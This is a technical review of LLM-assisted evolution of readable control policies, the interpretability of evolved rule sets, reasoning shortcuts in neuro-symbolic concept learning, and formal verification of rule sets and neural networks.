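Instead of changing a program at random, a language model can read it, work out what it does and write a plausible improvement. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, use one in MLES, a system that maintains a population of 16 Python programs. The model receives the code of selected parents, a one-sentence summary of each and one of four instructions:

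- write a policy that works in a completely different way;
- write a new policy based on an idea that the parents share;
- find a weakness in the parent's behaviour and revise its logic;
- adjust the parent's numerical settings.

For Lunar Lander and Car Racing, the model also receives a picture of the parent's behaviour. The Lunar Lander picture overlays snapshots of the spacecraft during one landing. In Car Racing, a program steers from a 96 × 96 pixel image, and the picture is a map of the track with the car's path and samples of the program's input images.

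Each run made 2,000 requests to the language model, GPT-4o-mini. The system tested each program on five landings or four tracks, for a total of 10,000 or 8,000 episodes per run. The main baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a network's policy in small, limited steps. PPO and DQN trained for the same number of episodes. Another baseline, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), ran much the same search without pictures.

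The Lunar Lander score combines reward, fuel use and safe landings. A score above 1 means every landing was safe. The Car Racing score is the percentage of the track covered. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, new landings | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
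| DQN | 1.02 | 0.51 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| EoH (no pictures) | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES and PPO performed about equally well. However, MLES maximised the scores in the table, while PPO trained on the tasks' usual rewards. MLES also started from a working program, while PPO started from random weights. Without that program, MLES reached only 0.67 on the training landings and 92.0 on the training tracks. With a newer language model, GPT-5-mini, it reached 1.01 and 100 from scratch, so a better model largely made up for the lack of a starting program.

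In a separate test on Lunar Lander, revising programs with pictures raised the best program's score by 4.4% on average. Revising with written coordinates of the spacecraft's path raised it by 3.6%, and revising with neither raised it by 1.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model some record of the spacecraft's behaviour.

Pictures can also reveal faults that the score doesn't reflect. One EoH program covered 100% of a track even though it left the road on the last bend and had to swing back. But someone has to design a suitable picture for each task.

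An MLES run on Car Racing cost about $0.42 in model fees. It took six and a half hours, compared with almost 33 hours for PPO, partly because MLES tested eight programs in parallel. When all 16 final programs voted on each action, the score on new landings rose from 0.82 to 0.90, but understanding a decision then required reading all 16 programs.

A second study of Lunar Lander was less favourable. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of prompting GPT-4o for new programs. FunSearch prompts include a series of programs ordered from worse to better, EoH uses several kinds of written instruction, and EvoEngineer adds statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. Each program's fitness was its average reward over ten episodes, and a reward of at least 200 counted as a successful episode.

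| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO | none | 214 | 60% |

The longer search used about a million simulated steps, as many as PPO. The program it found earned two thirds of PPO's average reward but succeeded more often. Guo and colleagues explain that evolved programs tend to either succeed decisively or fail completely, while a network handles unusual situations more smoothly.

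The difference in success rates is weak evidence because it would amount to a single landing over ten episodes. Variation between runs is also not reported for the longer search, and the shorter searches varied widely.

EoH scored almost nothing here, but in the MLES study it landed safely on average in training. In that study it started from a working program and had more than 40 times as many model calls. Those two advantages probably matter at least as much as the search design.

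### Fewer candidates, but familiar designs

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of candidates much further. For each of six Atari games, a language model wrote a program and revised it repeatedly, each time after receiving a record of one episode, to produce up to 20 versions.

| Study | Task | Programs or rule sets tested | Episodes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
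| de Vries and colleagues | Spring, noisy measurements | 15,000 | 32 |
| Hu, Tong and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 2,000 | 5 |
| Shahnazari and colleagues | Cart-pole | 1,000 | 5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 45–200 | 10 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | One Atari game | 20 | 1 |

The tasks are too different for a ranking, but Atari games are clearly harder than cart-pole. A language model can succeed in so few attempts because a single edit can implement a whole idea. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, so the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and halved the distance at which the paddle stopped moving. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode. Random mutation would have had to find the right variables and operation and a suitable number all at once.

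Informed edits still often fail. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier episode of the same run, and 28% scored at least a quarter worse than the previous episode. None of the programs crashed or returned an invalid action, so the low scores came from bad strategy. The model always revises the latest program, even if the one before it did better. However, the system stores the best program separately, which the system of Thoma and colleagues does not do.

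*HuGo* (2026), which uses a language model to write programs for a humanoid robot, reports that revisions rarely replace the original program's logic. It therefore repeats the whole process with new initial programs and keeps the most successful result.

A Snake-playing program shows how limiting this can be. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program that tracked the snake's head by its motion across the pixels. The model kept adjusting this method, and its first four versions ate 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples. It was then given code from another run, which tracked the squares of the game's grid and planned a path. Its next version used that approach and ate six apples, the number required.

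Explicitly asking for new designs can help. Without the instruction to write a completely different policy, MLES's training score on Car Racing fell from 98.7 to 87.5, though its score on the simpler Lunar Lander task hardly changed.

Programs for cart-pole and Lunar Lander are common online, so language models may also do well on these standard tasks partly by reproducing solutions from their training data. Guo and colleagues warn that results could be worse on tasks unlike those in the training data.

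The policies also get longer. The best Lunar Lander program in that study has 59 lines and divides the descent into three stages by altitude, each with its own thresholds for speed, tilt and sideways drift. A person can follow it, but has to check many more branches than in a policy with one or two rules.

For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues instead have the language model write a list of features, such as a joint's speed or a repeating rhythm, and use a random search to fit the weights that turn them into motor forces. With 20 features and six motors, there would be 120 weights. Each feature has a clear meaning, but a reader would struggle to predict the robot's gait from the weights.

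Separating structure from numbers makes a policy easier to adapt. The researchers took programs that had learned to play Flappy Bird and changed the game's physics. In three of the five cases where a program then failed, adjusting only its numbers let it survive the full test again. When gravity pointed upwards, the program needed a different structure.

### Policies that start from images

A Car Racing image consists of 27,648 colour values that mean little individually, so something has to turn them into useful quantities before a short rule can work.

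When policies in a population share no knowledge, each must learn to interpret images separately, so evolution repeats the same work many times. *ERL-Re²* (2022) gives this as the main reason why evolving policies from images is so inefficient. The system of Thoma and colleagues has to do similar work for each offspring.

One remedy is to separate vision from decisions. Leonardo Custode and Giovanni Iacca, who had evolved decision trees for simpler control tasks, later evolved a vision module together with the tree that uses its output. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) instead evolved agents that attend to only a small part of the picture. This shows where the agent looks, but not why it chooses an action.

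For the Atari games, Ahmed and colleagues used OCAtari, an existing tool that converts each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The evolved programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO was trained for 100,000 steps. When PPO was trained for 20 million steps, the programs still won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The evolved programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games.

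The programs' scores come from the best single episode in each run, which favours lucky episodes. OCAtari also solves much of the problem in advance by identifying the objects, and a new game or a real camera would need its own object detector.

A program can sometimes process images itself. The Car Racing programs find the road by its shade of grey, which the researchers had described to the language model. This works because the road in the game is always the same colour, but shadows or rain would make a real road much harder to find this way.

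Qiu and colleagues ran a broader test, with 170 tasks in 34 games. A language model wrote programs that played from screenshots alone. The model could test up to eight versions for a minute each and revise them between tests. The baseline, a neural controller with two billion parameters trained on 395 other games, played for three minutes. The table gives average progress towards the goal and, in brackets, the share of runs that reached it.

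| Type of game | Programs | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 43% (21%) | 27% (9%) |
| Platform | 29% (18%) | 23% (15%) |
| Puzzle | 71% (51%) | 36% (13%) |
| Runner | 53% (24%) | 43% (16%) |
| Simulation | 44% (25%) | 20% (9%) |
| All | 48% (28%) | 31% (13%) |

The programs led in every category, but the comparison favours them. The result for each program run is the best of up to eight versions, whereas the controller had one attempt and had not been trained on these games. The results therefore don't show how the programs would compare with a network trained by reinforcement learning on each game.

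A fairer comparison used the same language model both to write programs and to play directly on 31 of the tasks, most of them demanding. The programs averaged 32% progress, compared with 26% for direct play. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 points, so the programs may have had no real advantage. This test also counted the best of up to eight versions.

In Stack, a game where the player builds a tower from moving blocks, further training of the neural controller raised the average height only from 1.75 to 3.25 layers out of 30. In a simulated version of the game, a handwritten program completed the tower in 14 of 16 attempts. A suitable program can therefore be very effective, but a search still has to find it.

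### Where readable policies still fall short

The best of four program runs for each game task averaged 65% progress and reached the goal on 45% of tasks. Novice human players averaged 64% progress and reached the goal on 55% of tasks, although they played under different rules. Programs were weakest on platform games, which require precise jumps and continuous reactions.

Learned vision can also make rules unreadable. *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees to trained networks. Its Lunar Lander trees test position, speed and angle, so a person can read them directly. Its Atari trees test 16 features that an image network produces, labelled only F1 to F16, so a reader can't tell what a condition such as "F7 is above 0.3" refers to. Object detectors like OCAtari avoid this problem because their outputs have names.

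A neural network often still controls physical movement as well. *HuGo*'s readable programs send instructions to a fixed, pretrained policy that controls the robot's body, so a person can inspect how the robot approaches its task but not how it keeps its balance.

Opponents are another difficulty. *AutoHarness* (2026) used a language model to write complete policies for 16 one-player text games, after an average of about 89 rounds of revision. It left out two-player games, where a good policy has to anticipate the opponent and often needs to search through possible moves during play. Someone who can read the code for such a search may still be unable to predict the resulting move.

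The most favourable recent results depend on information that is rarely available outside a simulator. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of each environment. Its programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks while using much less experience. The tests included team battles in StarCraft and the control of simulated vehicles and robots. The source code specifies exactly how each action changes the environment and how the task awards points. No equivalent code exists for a hospital patient or a busy road, so a policy for either would still have to rely on measurements, trials or an imperfect model.

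## What a person can learn from an evolved rule set

People who call a policy readable may mean that they can work out its decision in a particular case, that they understand what it does in every case, or that they can change it without unwanted side effects. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone can follow the six-line mountain-car policy from the previous section, but it takes some work to see that it just pushes the car in the direction of travel. All three abilities depend on the atoms meaning what their names suggest, which the system of Thoma and colleagues doesn't guarantee.

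### Working out a single decision

To apply a prioritised rule set by hand, a person starts with the last rule, works upwards and stops at the first rule whose literals all hold. Dead rules never change the answer, but the person still has to read them.

The most direct way of evolving the five-rule target from earlier sections would leave a list of 29 rules with 161 literals, compared with 16 literals in the target. A reader can reject a rule at the first literal that fails, which takes about two checks per rule, but going through the whole list still takes about 55 checks on average over the 256 contexts, compared with nine for the five rules. Abstentions take the longest to work out because the reader has to eliminate every rule.

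*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) tested how readers coped with hand-written sets of rules of varying complexity. Almost every increase in complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and new intermediate concepts slowed them much more than repeated variables did. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes the design, in which people read rules about recipes or clinical cases and either checked a proposed answer or worked one out, while the researchers recorded accuracy, response time and satisfaction. These results suggest that dead rules slow readers down because each one adds a line, even if it repeats familiar literals. The evolved policies have no intermediate concepts, which should make them easier to read.

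Ordered rules may be harder to use than unordered ones. For *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), researchers asked 70 undergraduates to predict two cases with rules from five methods. Accuracy was lowest for the only method that joined its rules with "else-if". The researchers suspect the ordering was to blame, but the methods also produced different rules, so the survey can't isolate the effect of ordering. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites another comparison in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. It adds that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting, which is far fewer than the 29 in the evolved list but well above the target of five.

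Even an ordered list of rules is easier to use than a neural network. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a study in which people used a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network to answer five prompts. They rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and were faster with both (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The published statistics imply only about 15 participants, and a network is an easy baseline to beat in such a test.

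None of these studies used evolved rules in which the last applicable rule decides. Markos and colleagues leave studies with human coaches to future work, and Thoma and colleagues report no test with readers.

### Understanding the whole policy

A person can apply every rule correctly and still have little idea of what the policy does overall, mainly because rules have exceptions. Rule 1 of the target, for example, determines the policy's output in far fewer contexts than it seems to cover. An exception to an exception is even harder to follow, because the reader has to keep three rules in mind to know what one of them does.

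Markos and colleagues define several measures of this complexity. Policy size is the number of rules, and rule width is the average number of atoms in a rule's body. The flip count is the number of times the conclusion changes between h and not h from one rule to the next. Stack depth is the average number of layers of increasingly specific exceptions in the policy. The five-rule target has a rule width of 3.2 and a flip count of 3.

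Without priorities, the target takes seven rules instead of five, but a reader can understand each rule on its own. Studies of ordering support using the seven separate rules, while studies of length support using the five ordered ones. Nobody seems to have tested this trade-off directly.

Because studies with people are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring the time and memory a computer needs to run a policy. It argues these are reasonable proxies for how easily a person could work out the policy's decisions. Such measures could detect a long list of dead rules, but not whether a reader has grasped the overall strategy or whether an atom's name is correct.

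### Pruning a list by hand

Suppose evolution produced the following rules for the hallway heater, using the owner's records of 100 cold evenings:

1. cold, not window, not frost implies heat
2. cold, not window implies heat
3. not cold, not window, frost implies heat
4. cold, window, frost implies heat
5. cold, frost implies heat
6. cold, window, not frost implies not heat

Here "window" means the window is open. The list makes the right decision on all 100 evenings, but it has 16 literals and isn't easy to understand.

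Rule 1 is dead because rule 2 applies whenever rule 1 does and reaches the same conclusion. Rule 5 makes rule 4 dead in the same way. Deleting rules 1 and 4 leaves ten literals and doesn't change the decision in any of the eight possible contexts, so a program could delete them automatically.

Rule 3 is different. It heats a hall that is already warm, which makes no sense, but the records contain only cold evenings, so no example ever tested it. Selection could have kept it as a neutral mutation. Deleting it changes a decision, so someone who knows what the heater is for has to approve the change. Three rules with seven literals remain:

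- cold, not window implies heat
- cold, frost implies heat
- cold, window, not frost implies not heat

In a cold hall, the heater runs if the window is shut or there is frost outside, and otherwise stays off. The rules no longer contradict one another, so their order doesn't matter. They make the same decisions as the owner's original three rules, including abstaining when the hall is warm, but without an exception to an exception.

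In control tasks, a program can't check every context because the measurements are continuous. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune decision trees extracted from trained networks one edit at a time. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the edit only if it passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that performance hasn't fallen by more than a set margin. Small losses could still add up if each test compared the policy only with the previous version. For example, 20 edits that each lowered performance by 1% would together lower it by about 18%. Comparing each version with the original avoids this.

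### Changing a policy safely

Pruning also makes a policy safer to edit, because a dead rule can take effect once the rule that overrides it is deleted. Suppose the owner insulates the pipes, no longer needs to heat the hall during frost when the window is open, and deletes "cold, frost implies heat". In the original six-rule list, this doesn't change when the heater runs. Rule 2 still turns it on when the window is shut, and rule 4, which had been dead, now turns it on when the window is open.

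In the pruned list, the same deletion makes the policy abstain when the hall is cold, the window is open and there is frost. The owner can then remove "not frost" from the last rule so the heater stays off in that context too.

Adding a rule at the end is more predictable than deleting one. The new rule "cold, window implies not heat" would make the same change in either list, and it can affect decisions only when the hall is cold and the window is open. With eight atoms, a new rule with m literals can change at most 2^(8−m) decisions, and a program can list them all before the owner accepts the edit.

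Such a list helps only if "window" is true when the window is open. If the network had learned to output "true" for a shut window, the new rule would turn the heater off on the 70 recorded evenings when the window was shut.

### Identical decisions with opposite meanings

This kind of reversal can easily happen when the rules and the network both learn from final decisions alone. Thoma and colleagues don't discuss the problem, but it follows from their design. The convention that a 1 means "true" and a 2 means "false" exists only in the program that creates the data, so the network gets no labels showing which digit should count as true.

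One can build a mirror image of any organism. For every image, the mirror network outputs 1 − q where the original outputs q. The mirror policy flips every literal in the rules' bodies but keeps their conclusions the same.

| | Original | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | not p5, not p6, p7 implies h | p5, p6, not p7 implies h |
| Reading of the images 2, 2, 1 | false, false, true | true, true, false |
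| Decision | h | h |

The training loss is the same too. In the original, the probability that this rule's body is true is (1 − q5)(1 − q6)q7. The mirror network gives p5 a probability of 1 − q5, p6 a probability of 1 − q6, and "not p7" a probability of 1 − (1 − q7) = q7, so the product is the same. This is true of every context, so the contexts that lead to a label have the same total weight and the semantic loss doesn't change. Since the decisions also match, the two organisms have the same fitness and test accuracy.

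The search also favours neither convention. A random context is as likely as its opposite, simplification ignores whether a literal is positive or negative, and random starting weights favour neither digit. About half of the successful runs should therefore end with the reversed convention. Thoma and colleagues don't report checking which convention their networks learned. Their reconstruction loss couldn't have shown this, because the decoder can learn to draw a 1 from "false" as easily as from "true".

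Supplying the five-rule target policy in advance would prevent the reversal. A network that reversed the digits would read a row of eight 2s as eight true atoms, and the policy would abstain, although the correct decision is not h. Learning the rules as well removes this check on what the atoms mean.

There are more equivalent versions when the atoms don't share a detector. If each of the eight atoms had its own network, any combination of them could be reversed, giving 2⁸ = 256 versions. If one network read "cold", "window" and "frost" from a single photograph of the hall, it could also swap their names. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign the names and 2³ = 8 ways to reverse the atoms, so 48 versions would make the same decisions.

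In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe concepts learned in this way as anonymous. They count reordering and negation as harmless if the learned rules compensate for them, because someone can match the concepts to their proper names later. This takes little work for the digits. If the detector is right 99% of the time under one convention or the other, a majority vote over three labelled images picks the wrong convention only about three times in 10,000. Someone has to make this check before anyone reads or edits the rules.

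### Reasoning shortcuts

Renaming can't correct every misreading. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) analysed reasoning shortcuts, in which a system makes accurate decisions using concepts with unintended meanings. The analysis covers systems with fixed rules.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time, but its explanation is wrong. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

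Four factors determine which shortcuts are possible:

- **The rules.** If "a or b" determines the label, the network can confuse a with b. If every combination of a and b has its own label, it can't.
- **The training examples.** Suppose a network learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are 60 ways to read the four digits that fit both sums. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one.
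- **The training loss.** A network that has to redraw its input can't treat two different digits as the same, though it can still exchange them.
- **The network's freedom.** Suppose the label records whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it reads each digit separately with the same weights, only the complete reversal of 0 and 1 remains.

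*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that ruling out every exchange of two concepts is necessary but not sufficient to prevent reasoning shortcuts, because a network may still mix up three or more concepts in a cycle. For example, it might read red as amber, amber as green and green as red.

Bortolotti and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcuts" for the failures that occur when the system also learns the rules. For a task where the label records whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when they are learned.

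The hallway heater shows how a joint shortcut could mislead a reader. Suppose the network sees the whole photograph and learns to make "window" true only when the window is open and there is no frost. Two rules are then enough:

1. cold implies heat
2. window implies not heat

This policy is right on all 100 evenings, but a reader would conclude that an open window always turns the heater off, even in a frost. Reversing or swapping the names wouldn't correct that mistake.

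### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that many benchmark studies have found shortcuts, but that it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications. Bortolotti and colleagues measured the problem on three tasks. In the table, "given" means DeepProbLog with the correct rules, and "learned" means a related system that learns its own. Each number is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. The researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as possible before scoring them, so simple renaming doesn't explain the low scores.

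| Task | Rules | Decisions | Concepts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Is the sum odd? | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Is the sum odd? | learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Classify scenes of objects | given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Classify scenes of objects | learned | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Adding digits has no shortcuts, and both systems learned the correct concepts. On the other two tasks, their decisions were nearly perfect but their concepts were mostly wrong. A label that gives the sum of two digits has 19 possible values, while one that says whether the sum is odd has only two, so it reveals much less about the digits. The policies of Thoma and colleagues also have only two possible labels.

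However, their experiment allows far fewer shortcuts than these tasks do. One detector reads all eight images and has to distinguish only two digits. If it treats all 1s alike and all 2s alike, it can read them correctly, reverse them, or give every image the same value. Giving every image the same value produces the same decision every time, as in the stuck runs, so it can't reach 99% accuracy unless nearly all the labels are the same. In a successful run, the detector has almost certainly learned to tell the digits apart, though it may have them reversed.

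The rules can still be wrong where there are no labelled examples. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network with a learned decision layer to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd, but left out all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The network could then succeed by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, a method that fails on the missing pairs. Its F1 score was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. The evolutionary experiment likewise has no labelled examples for contexts in which the target abstains, so an evolved rule may not be meaningful there.

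### Remedies

The most obvious way to prevent shortcuts is to label some concepts directly. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts on benchmarks with digits, geometric patterns and simple scenes, but not on one with real driving images. In the worst case, someone would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and misidentify the rest.

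*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to reduce the amount of labelling needed. The network compares each input with a small set of labelled examples and chooses the concept whose examples the input most resembles. This works if inputs that show the same concept form clear clusters in the network's internal representation. Handwritten 1s and 2s probably form such clusters, but signs of a disease on a scan might not.

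Concept labels help less when the rules are learned too. In the experiment with missing pairs, labelling every digit raised the score on those pairs from 0.01 to only 0.40. The score reached 0.97 when Bortolotti and colleagues also gave the decision layer the true digits with the correct decisions. An evolved policy might also need a person to choose a few contexts from outside the training data and supply the right decision for each.

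Training on several tasks that share concepts can also narrow the possibilities. In the example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 readings fit the sums. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger reduces these to 15. Adding the product instead leaves four, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading, but ruling out the other three also requires the label for which digit is larger.

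Adding tasks can't remove the reversal from evolved policies if the rules for every task are learned, because flipping all the literals in all the policies still gives the same decisions. At least one task needs a rule written by a person. For example, if the heater's owner also recorded when a frost alarm went off, and fixed the rule "frost implies alarm", the network's "frost" output would have to have its ordinary meaning.

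Methods that need no extra labels help less. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already discussed the limitations of reconstruction with fixed rules. Bortolotti and colleagues found that, with learned rules, reconstruction, an entropy penalty and contrastive learning didn't improve the quality of the concepts or rules. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same reading, did stop networks from merging different concepts.

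Even if shortcuts can't be prevented, comparing several networks can reveal some of them. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks to solve the same task with different concepts where possible. If the networks disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, a user knows to distrust their readings of pedestrians and red lights. Ensembles of five to ten networks were enough in practice. Thoma and colleagues ran evolution five times for each target, so comparing the five final networks on the same images would show whether some had reversed the digits. All five could agree and still be reversed, so someone would also need to check a few labelled images.

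### What the rules explain

Thoma and colleagues write that the learned rules "explain the system's reasoning", but this is true only of the step from context to decision. The system uses the evolved rules themselves to make that decision, whereas NeuroRule's rules approximate a separate network. The step from images to context happens inside a network that is as opaque as any other. A person can learn from the rules that p5 and p6 led to a decision, but not why the network classified p5 as false.

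Part of the system remains opaque, but the rules confine that part to named concepts, which people can test one at a time. When a decision is wrong, the system can display the eight readings it used, and a person can compare them with the eight images to see whether the network misread one or the rules are at fault. A network that goes straight from the images to a decision has no intermediate readings to check.

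Testing a detector also takes fairly little work. If it makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen labelled images, its error rate on similar images is below 1% with 95% confidence. Each detector needs one such test, however many rules the policy has, so eight atoms need one test if they share a detector and eight if each has its own.

The test images have to include the right combinations, though. In the shortcut where "window" means "open and no frost", the network is wrong only on the five evenings when the window was open during a frost. A test on all 100 evenings would show 95% accuracy, and the owner might dismiss the errors as noise. Testing frosty evenings with an open window separately would show that the network is wrong on all of them.

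Someone also has to know what each atom is supposed to mean, which is easy for digits and windows. If evolution used an atom for a pattern in medical scans that no doctor had a name for, the rule would still be short and easy to apply, but nobody could label the images needed to test it.

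## What can be proved about an evolved policy

A test shows how often a policy was right on a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets the proof's conditions. Before proving anything, a person has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the policy must always or never do. For the five-rule target from earlier sections, one specification might be that the policy never concludes h when p5 and p6 are false and p8 is true.

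### A proof by cases

Rules 3 to 5 are enough to prove this:

- Rule 3: not p5, not p6 implies not h
- Rule 4: not p5, not p6, p7 implies h
- Rule 5: not p5, not p6, p7, p8 implies not h

If the context contains p7, rule 5 applies, and since rule 5 has the highest priority, the decision is not h. If it doesn't, rules 4 and 5 can't apply, but rule 3 does. Rule 3 overrides rules 1 and 2, so the decision is again not h.

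This short argument covers 32 full contexts, or 3⁵ = 243 contexts when we include those in which some of the other five atoms are unknown. But p8 has to be known, because if p7 is true and p8 is unknown, the policy concludes h by rule 4.

The policy can conclude h even when p5 and p6 are false, so the stronger statement that rule 3 alone might suggest, that it never does, is false. An attempt to prove that statement soon produces a counterexample, the context in which p7 is true and p8 is false.

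An error of this kind may not show up in test scores. Evolution stops when an organism gets 99% of the validation examples right, and each of the 88 labelled contexts makes up about 1.1% of them. If one context happened to make up less than 1%, an organism could decide it wrongly every time and still pass.

### How a solver checks larger rule sets

With eight atoms, a program can try all 256 contexts. With 60 atoms there are about 10¹⁸ contexts, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, can usually avoid most of this work.

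The programmer first writes the policy as a formula. If B1 to B5 stand for the bodies of the five rules, the policy concludes h exactly when this is true:

(B4 and not B5) or (B1 and not B2 and not B3 and not B4 and not B5)

The programmer then adds the conditions "not p5", "not p6" and "p8", and runs the solver to look for a context that satisfies everything. Any such context is a counterexample. If none exists, the specification is proved.

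Here the added conditions make B3 true, so the second half of the formula is false. B4 reduces to p7, and so does B5, because p8 is true. The first half therefore becomes "p7 and not p7", which is a contradiction, so the solver has ruled out all 32 contexts without trying any of them. On harder problems, it guesses a value for an atom and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it and never tries that combination again.

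A solver can also check whether a pruned list makes the same decisions as the original by looking for a context in which they differ. Solvers such as Z3 handle numbers as well, so they can check rules that compare a speed or an angle with a threshold.

Some rule sets are still hard to check. A logic puzzle made of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can be turned into a policy. The policy starts with the rule "s implies h", where s is an extra atom. Each clause then gets a higher-priority rule that concludes not h when the clause fails. For the example clause, this rule is "not a, b, not c implies not h". The policy concludes h in some context exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Checking rule sets is therefore NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to confirm but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

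A prioritised list can also guarantee a specification without a solver. If the owner adds "not p5, not p6, p8 implies not h" as the last rule, no earlier rule can override it. To preserve the guarantee, evolution would have to insert new rules before this one instead of at the end. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a similar approach for neural networks, using layers that give forbidden outputs a probability of zero.

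### Proofs about neural networks

Neural networks can be verified too. Many of them are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit has two cases, and once a program has fixed the case for every unit, the whole network is a linear function that is easy to check. For example, the small network

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

always returns its input. If x is positive, the result is x − 0. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x), which is also x.

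Each ReLU unit has two cases, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in this respect networks and rule sets are equally hard in the worst case. Their algorithm avoids most of the combinations by starting from values that may violate some of the ReLU conditions, repairing them step by step, and splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

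Katz and colleagues tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, while earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20. The team proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days or never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186, with a time limit of just under two minutes for each check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of each unit over all permitted inputs. If the bounds on the output don't settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter ones. It solved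 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

The table shows some of the winner's results. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
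| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100–35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are much smaller than VGG-16, but their operations are harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. For traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any network safe.

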